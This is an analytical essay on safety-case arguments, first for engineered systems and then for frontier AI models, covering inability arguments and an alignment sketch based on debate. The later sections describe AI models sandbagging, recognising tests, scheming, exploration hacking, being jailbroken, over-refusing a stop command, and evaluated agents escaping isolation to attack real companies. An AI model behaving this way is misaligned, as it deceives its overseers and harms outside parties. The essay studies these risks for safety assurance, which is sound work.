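Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, separates contracts that apply to all systems from those that apply only to some. "The timer stops the pump after 9,000 cycles of the supply" is the first kind, and "after 180 seconds" is the second. Labelling them this way would have alerted the integrator to the generator problem. Sljivo also warns that checking contracts against each other doesn't show that a component meets its own contract, so the evidence for that has to come with the component.

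A good record in earlier systems can be part of this evidence if the circumstances were similar. Conmy and Bate propose that the integrator compare the circumstances one at a time, because two systems may use the same processor but run at different temperatures. They also compare the hazards, because a timer that sometimes stops a pump early may be harmless at a water tank but dangerous in a cooling system.

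Hawkins, Miyazawa and colleagues, in *Assurance Cases for Block-configurable Software*, show how to record a component's assumptions precisely enough to prove things about them. Their software consists of ready-made components, such as an adder and a square-root function. Configuration data determine which components run and in what order. R is that the software doesn't disturb the rest of the system. They work out one part of R in detail, that the software always finishes. For each component, they calculate constraints on the data that guarantee this, and C is that the data meet those constraints.

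The adder's data, for example, include a number of inputs and a list of scaling factors, and the list must have exactly as many entries as there are inputs. Data with five inputs and four factors break this rule. Hawkins and colleagues consider three ways to show that the data follow such rules:

- People can review the data, which is easy for simple rules but gives low assurance and isn't feasible for complex data.
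- A software tool can generate the data in a way that enforces the rules, but then the tool has to be reliable.
- An automatic solver can prove that the data follow the rules, which potentially gives the highest assurance but isn't feasible for all data and rules.

They treat another condition differently. Their example program solves quadratic equations, so the coefficient of x² must not be zero. The program receives this coefficient as an input while it runs, and the proofs about the configuration data may assume that it isn't zero. An integrator whose system can produce a zero has to add a check before calling the program.

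### Reopening the step after a change

A change can affect any part of a substitution step. A new timer affects Q, a new pump affects C, and a filter unit in the tank can mean that C and Q no longer imply R. A new use for the tank, such as storing acid, may change R, because a spill that was acceptable with water no longer is. New information, such as an operator's report that the tank nearly overflowed, can also be a reason to review the step again, even without any physical change.

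*Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts* (Jaradat, 2015) quotes two British rules on when to revise a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's handbook on ship safety required an update after a change in design or use that affects safety, or when somebody identifies a new hazard. Railway regulations from 1994 required a revision whenever the contents would otherwise become "inaccurate or incomplete". The railway rule is useful for C because it also covers changes in the surroundings that the company did not make.

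It is hard to find out how far the effects of a change reach. Jaradat gives the example of the 1988 train collision at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people. A signal had failed because workers didn't properly secure old wires after installing new ones, and staff didn't fully understand why it was important to check the wiring. The signalling system had no safety case. Jaradat suggests that a safety case explaining the wiring checks might have helped to prevent the accident, but only if the workers had known about it and followed it.

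How much work a change causes depends partly on how the author divided the argument. Hawkins and colleagues keep the argument about each component separate from the argument about the data, with these results:

| Change | What somebody has to redo |
|---|---|
| A new function that uses existing components | Show that its configuration data meet the constraints, and add this to the overall argument |
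| New data for an existing function | Show that the new data meet the constraints |
| A new component | Analyse the component, check the data against any new constraints, and reassess the code that runs the components |

In the first two cases, the proofs about the components stay valid because they cover all data that meet the constraints. Testing a component with typical data wouldn't reveal the constraints, so engineers would have to test again whenever the data changed.

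Software can follow the links in a safety case to find the claims that a change affects. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool that does this for automated driving systems. The tool repeats the checks that the change affects directly. Claims that depend on those checks may not need rechecking if the new results match the old ones. Suppose the tank's owner replaces a broken pump with one of the same type. Somebody has to measure the flow again, but if it is still at most 100 litres a minute, the rest of the argument can stay as it is.

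The tool can only follow links that somebody has recorded. The original argument contained no link between the tank's capacity and objects inside it, so a search for the effects of a new filter would have found nothing. After a physical change, a reviewer still has to ask how R could now fail.

### Dynamic assurance cases

A dynamic assurance case is an assurance case that people or software keep up to date with new evidence and data from operation, and use to decide whether the system may continue to run. Diemert traces the term to work by Denney and colleagues in 2015. The data often come from safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold and is attached to a claim. At the tank, an indicator for C could be the number of runs that start with less than 400 litres free, with a threshold of zero.

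Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach an indicator to the claim that a program detects traffic cones at road works. In tests before operation, the program detected 95.66 per cent of cones, finding 2,334 and missing 106. During operation, the indicator counts a violation for every camera frame in which the program misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the method updates confidence in the claim, raising it slowly if there were no violations and lowering it at once if there were any. They chose this rule over ordinary Bayesian updating so that the system responds promptly to danger.

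In a driving simulator, confidence fell after violations and then slowly recovered. But calculating the indicator requires the true number of cones, which the simulator provides. A car on a real road would need another way to find the cones its detector missed. The indicator is also a weak substitute for the claim. A frame counts as a success even if the detector misses four out of ten cones or the frame contains no cones, so driving on a road without cones increases confidence in the detector. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning and that they assume successive groups of frames are independent.

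Diemert's example is a low-cost ventilator that a University of British Columbia group designed during the Covid-19 pandemic but did not take beyond a prototype. No public safety case met all of Diemert's selection criteria, which included live data, so Diemert used the ventilator's existing safety case and invented the indicators, field reports and some of the evidence. In the scenario, hospitals use 100 ventilators half of the time, for a total of 54,000 hours every 45 days. The first report contains no memory failures, but the second contains one, which makes the rate 1 in 108,000 hours, above the warning threshold of 1 in a million. Belief in the top claim drops from "high" to "skeptical", and the manufacturer tells hospitals to stop using the ventilators or restart them every 24 hours.

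Restarting the ventilators keeps them in use, but it adds a condition to C that hospital staff have to maintain, much as Patriot crews had to restart their systems. In the scenario, engineers then correct the software but don't repeat all the tests. Until they do, the missing evidence keeps belief in the top claim too low for a new release.

In this example, the indicator is much better at raising an alarm than at showing that the ventilator is safe. A single failure in the first million hours triggers a warning. But if the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000 hours, ten times the warning threshold, the first report would still contain no failures about 58 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in a million hours, the manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take almost seven years with 100 ventilators.

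Data from operation can also lead to automatic changes. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes an underwater vehicle that can reconfigure itself. Software checks each new configuration against the vehicle's requirements and adds the result to a partly finished safety case. In terms of the substitution step, the check proves Q again for the new configuration.

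*ACCESS* (2024), a method for building systems around their safety cases, limits such automation by allowing the software that evaluates the case to report whether it is still valid, but not to control the system. The system can use the report to return to a safe state. An error in the evaluation cannot drive the equipment directly, but a wrong report can still trigger an unnecessary stop or fail to trigger a necessary one. The developer therefore has to include the evaluation software in the timing budget and provide evidence that its reports are correct.

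## Applying the method to general-purpose AI models

A ventilator or an airliner has a known job, so the author of its safety case can state where and how people will use it. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code, can do many different jobs, such as writing school essays, operating a company's software and answering a doctor's questions. Researchers and developers have begun to write safety cases for such models anyway, and these cases contain substitution steps.

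### Why the context is hard to state

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers present general-purpose AI models as suitable for many uses and rarely specify an intended context, although safety depends on it. The technical debate has therefore moved from context to capability. Developers examine whether a model could escape human control or help somebody build a weapon, rather than whether it is safe in a particular hospital. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model itself "upstream" safety and work on a particular use "downstream" safety.

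Claims about capability still contain conditions about the world. The AI company Google DeepMind worries that a model could significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, a capability that Habli and colleagues discuss. Such harm requires a person who wants to cause it and can get the materials. An author who switches from context to capability has hidden these conditions in the wording, and a reviewer should ask the author to list them in C.

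For a public chatbot, an accurate C is very weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the typical operating context as widespread deployment, with many users interacting with the system in open-ended ways. This context excludes almost nothing, so Q has to imply R nearly by itself. Testing doesn't easily establish a Q that strong, because a model's performance depends on how people adapt it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that results are sensitive to prompts and further training, and that an evaluation covering only a few of these choices poorly predicts results for the rest.

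By contrast, a company that builds a model into its own product knows the context but can't control or inspect the model. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the BIG argument to engineers in this position. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried out the extended argument on Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for a car. They gave four language models the same 30 commands for motorway, junction and parking situations. One model refused an instruction to stop. This kind of excessive caution could cause a crash here, though it may only annoy somebody using a model at a desk.

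The models' response times also varied, from under 0.1 seconds to many seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres during a three-second delay, which is more than the 40.4-metre gap in the following-distance example. Thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures would occur on the road, and the experimenters claim only that the failures exist.

In BIG, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", Habli and colleagues link an argument about the model to one about the system around it, and link the system argument to one about ethics, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The system argument has to cover operation both inside and outside the defined context. They propose that developers show, with high confidence, that a model lacks behaviours that would be worrying in any context, such as hiding what it does during testing. The risk of harm is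 then assessed once the deployment context is settled.

This division of labour works for a hospital or a car maker, although even there the written context may be wrong. In one of the proposal's examples, the official procedure for intravenous drugs in intensive care requires a written prescription first, but in emergencies doctors may tell nurses to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that insists on the prescription could delay urgent treatment. The proposal is harder to follow for a public chatbot because nobody settles the context, so the downstream assessment has no natural starting point.

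### Failing tests as a substitute for being unable to do harm

An inability argument claims that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* applies this to cyberattacks. It divides the danger into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The evaluators set "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The substitution can be written as follows:

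- R: the model doesn't enable a technical non-expert to carry out this attack as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
- Q: in every test set-up, the score stays below a threshold on two sets of exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
- C: the exercises and the threshold reflect what a real attack requires, no attacker gets more out of the model than the evaluators did, and the model didn't underperform on purpose.

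We expect a harmless model to fail the exercises, but a dangerous one might also fail if the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time. Most of the work goes into supporting C because it has to rule this out.

Whether R holds can depend on the attackers' tools. Suppose apprentices solve 25 of 50 exercises, the evaluators set the threshold at 20, and non-experts using the model solve 14. Someone then publishes software that helps the model plan its work, and non-experts using both solve 22. This is above the threshold but below the apprentices' score, so R still holds because of the margin between the two. If the software raised the non-experts' score to 26, R would be false, although the original test report would still be accurate.

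The template acknowledges this problem. For the most capable attackers, it recommends that evaluators give the model tools such as a web browser, train it further on relevant data, and keep improving the set-up until more effort brings little gain. It also suggests cautious thresholds. But a government's hackers may have a private collection of software weaknesses to train the model on, which evaluators can't reproduce. The apprentices' score is also uncertain, because people in an experiment may try less hard than real attackers. Evaluators under commercial pressure might also pick exercises that the model does badly on.

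Some of the template's side-claims have no supporting evidence. One is that the adequacy of the tests depends only on the choice of exercises and the thresholds. Another is that the only important reasons a test might underestimate the model are insufficient effort by the evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model. Both of these could be false, but a third, that all cyberattacks are either conventional or novel, is true by definition.

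Developers are supposed to test at least the easiest risk models, on the theory that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This reasoning has a gap too, because an AI model could be bad at an easy attack and good at a harder one.

The template handles novel attacks differently, because nobody can write exercises for an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer instead presents evidence that it monitors for new attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the diagram connects this evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. The missing argument is another substitution. R is that novel attacks cause no unacceptable harm, and Q is that the developer would notice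 them and withdraw the model. C must then include that harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to react in time. It must also exclude models that anyone can download, since nobody can withdraw the copies. The template lists both difficulties, as well as the developer's strong incentive not to withdraw a product, but leaves whoever writes the full case to resolve them.

### How an inability argument expires

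Capture-the-flag exercises test single skills, whereas a real attack on a company may need dozens of steps in the right order. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network on which an attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. A developer could have argued that its model couldn't attack a company network unaided because no model could complete this simulation. That premise was true until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to finish the whole attack, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

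In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that large jumps in ability don't always require a new model release. A safety case that identifies the model only as "Claude Mythos Preview" would therefore seem to cover both versions, although the evidence came from only one of them.

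With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 might be luck. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this favourably for the newer one about 18 per cent of the time. The success on the second network makes luck a less likely explanation. Either way, the successes undermine an inability argument, because a single success shows that the model can do the task. Failures are much less informative, since a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

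The simulation also differs from real networks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network. Completing the simulation therefore doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended bank. As with the stronger pump at the tank, the developer has lost the argument for R, but R may still be true. Restoring the argument requires a harder test, and harder tests are running out. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the latest models had saturated AISI's test environment.

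OpenAI's own classifications changed just as quickly. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the higher "Critical" level. The two classifications were about seven months apart, far less than the service life of an aircraft or a reactor protection system.

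The developer of a model classified like this can no longer use an inability argument and needs a different Q. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. R can stay the same, but Q becomes "the safeguards refuse requests for this kind of help". C now includes the conditions that the unrestricted version doesn't leak and that users can't get around the refusals. A reviewer should start with the last condition because it has failed before. Habli and colleagues cite a joint British and American evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which jailbreaks (specially designed prompts) got the model to assist with potentially harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a much older model, and this result doesn't show how well Astra's safeguards work.

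An author can prepare for expiry by specifying in C the exact model version, the tools in the test and a retest date. The template's revision protocol serves a similar purpose when the threats change.

### Models that recognise tests

Every test-based argument assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A pump timer can't detect whether it is on a bench or at the tank, but a language model's instructions may contain signs of a test, such as a made-up company name or a task with an unusually neat answer. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

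Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsafe model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Evaluators run 100 independent tests, and a safe model would pass them all:

| Share of tests the unsafe model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 5 billion |
| 90 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |

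If the evaluators started out thinking the model was as likely to be safe as unsafe, then after 100 passes they should in the first case be almost certain that it is safe, in the second 88 per cent sure, and in the third only 55 per cent sure. More tests of the same kind would help little in the third case, where the evaluators need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

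The problem affects inability arguments as well, because a model could recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Safety case template for frontier AI* proposes training the model further on examples of successful solutions, which should bring out any ability it is hiding. The authors admit that this can fail if the examples suit the model poorly or if the training doesn't carry over to new tasks. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but those models were far weaker than the models of 2026, so a safety case written now can't rely on that judgement.

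Measurements of whether a remedy works have the same weakness. Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced the measured rate of scheming, the covert pursuit of the model's own goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The figures would be the same if the model had only become better at recognising tests, so the developer needs separate evidence to rule that out.

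### Honest answers to most questions

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that is able to do serious harm and tries to argue that it won't. The imagined system does AI research inside an AI company. One copy of the model, which can't run code, advises the developers. Another works as an agent in an offline data centre. The developers send the agent a question, and after perhaps 12 hours of work it returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by faking data.

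People may be unable to judge the work of such an agent directly, so the developers train it through debate. One copy of the model supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and an opposing copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge decides the final, smallest question, and the developers reward the copies based on that decision. The rules are supposed to make honesty the best strategy for both copies, where "honesty" means only that the answers are correct.

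The safety case has four key claims. Three of them support Q: the training has taught the model to play the debate game well, good play leads to mostly correct answers, and continued training keeps the error rate low during use. The remaining claim is the substitution step:

- R: the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome, in this case successful sabotage.
- Q: the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, written ε.
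- C: sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, one run at error rate ε contains fewer than that, and the agent can't continue in one run what it started in another.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1 per cent and Z is 30. If the 1 per cent limit applies to every run, a run contains at most 10 bad actions, which is too few for the agent to succeed. If the limit is only an average over many runs, one run in ten could contain 100 bad actions while the other nine contain none. The average would still be 10 per run, but the agent could succeed in one run out of ten. Independent errors would almost never cluster like this, but Buhl and colleagues deliberately assume that the agent uses its errors as skilfully as an adversary would, and an adversary would concentrate them. The author should therefore prove a limit for each run.

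C also needs a limit on time. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, that grows like

ρ k √T + ρ ε′ T

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the number of steps between rounds of retraining, T is the total number of steps, and ε′ is the error rate left after the initial training. The second term is proportional to T. If ε′ is 1 in 1,000, a million steps can contribute the equivalent of 1,000 worst-case decisions. A deployment that is low-stakes for a month may not be low-stakes for ten years.

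The continued training is supposed to keep Q true, but it may also make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to sabotage the research. If Z fell from 30 to 8 in the example, 10 errors would be enough. Buhl and colleagues list this as an objection without resolving it. They also mention that a paper could mislead its readers without containing a false statement, which a limit on false answers doesn't prevent.

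Q itself rests on unfinished research. Nobody can check all the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with those of an imaginary debate that explores every argument and counterargument. If each claim splits into ten smaller ones, five levels down there are already 100,000 claims to judge, whereas the real debate follows a single path. The safety case needs evidence both that the real debate gives nearly the same answers and that the imaginary one would be right. Several things could go wrong:

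- A debater may present a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues hope that their new debate rules avoid this.
- Human judges may share a bias, which training would then reinforce. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out.
- The model may avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never rewards them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to exclude it.
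- Tiny changes in the estimated probabilities may change the answer. Under the proposed rules the system then gives no answer, so this makes it less useful but not necessarily less safe.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. They also restrict the sketch to settings where a few errors do little damage. If one bad action could be catastrophic, both the substitution step and the plan to correct errors through later training fail.

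The sketch is still a good model for stating a context, because its conditions can be checked. An inspector can visit a data centre, look for outside connections and watch staff reset the machines, but could not check all the users of a public chatbot in this way.

### Test environments that were not isolated

A test of dangerous cyber abilities has its own safety argument, even if nobody writes it down. The required property, R, is that the test harms nobody outside the company. The simpler property, Q, is that the evaluators give the model only simulated targets. Q suffices in context C, where the model can't reach anything else. Inspecting this isolation matters because developers have been wrong about it.

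This C was false for an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concerns an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, before the evaluators knew that their isolation had failed. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

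METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were isolated neither from the outside world nor from each other. The debate sketch depends on both kinds of isolation, because agents that communicate between runs could add up their bad actions until they reach Z. METR also found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, which is a reason to doubt that models treat a test like ordinary work.

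Anthropic had the same kind of failure. According to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Since two developers were affected within a few months, a reviewer can't safely assume isolation by default.

These incidents show that gathering evidence for the inability argument can itself be dangerous. To support Q, evaluators should draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, but the harder they try, the more harm the model can do if the isolation fails. Someone therefore has to test the isolation beforehand by trying to find a way out. If developers stop testing the model instead, the evidence for inability becomes outdated. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations for a time.

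### The dispute over safety cases for AI models

Feakins, Habli and Morgan support safety cases for AI but criticise how AI researchers have used them. They think most published examples consider only whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument that it is safe. They want AI developers to record decisions from the start, including what to leave out of the training data.

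They illustrate this with knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers can't remove all of this knowledge from the training data because there is too much data. Training with human feedback makes the model less willing to share the knowledge, and a further round of training reduces the remaining risk. Someone with the authority to accept the risk that is left then does so, along with any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more. The advantage for a substitution step is that developers can change the model to make Q true, instead of hoping to find it true at the end. A car maker benefits much less because it buys the model ready-made.

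Other critics doubt the whole approach. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also discuss an objection by Bowen and others that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. They reply that in established practice the assessment continues until the system is retired. Safety cases should work that way, but practice can be much worse. Hawkins recalls the British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review called its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible.

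The best argument for applying the method is that developers already rely on the same reasoning without writing it down. A company that releases a model after the model fails some dangerous-capability tests has assumed that the tests were good enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* states that assumption as a claim that others can challenge. Buhl and colleagues found that writing their sketch gave them new research questions, which became part of AISI's research agenda. In both works, the gaps in the diagram are easy to find. According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to writing safety cases for future models above certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to writing similar documents.

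A visible gap is useful only if it can change the decision to release the model, which requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* states the threshold in words because a number would suggest a precision that nobody has. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets the owner of the risk stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the possible loss is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, so the developer can't use the rule to decide when to stop unless someone first assigns the loss a finite value.
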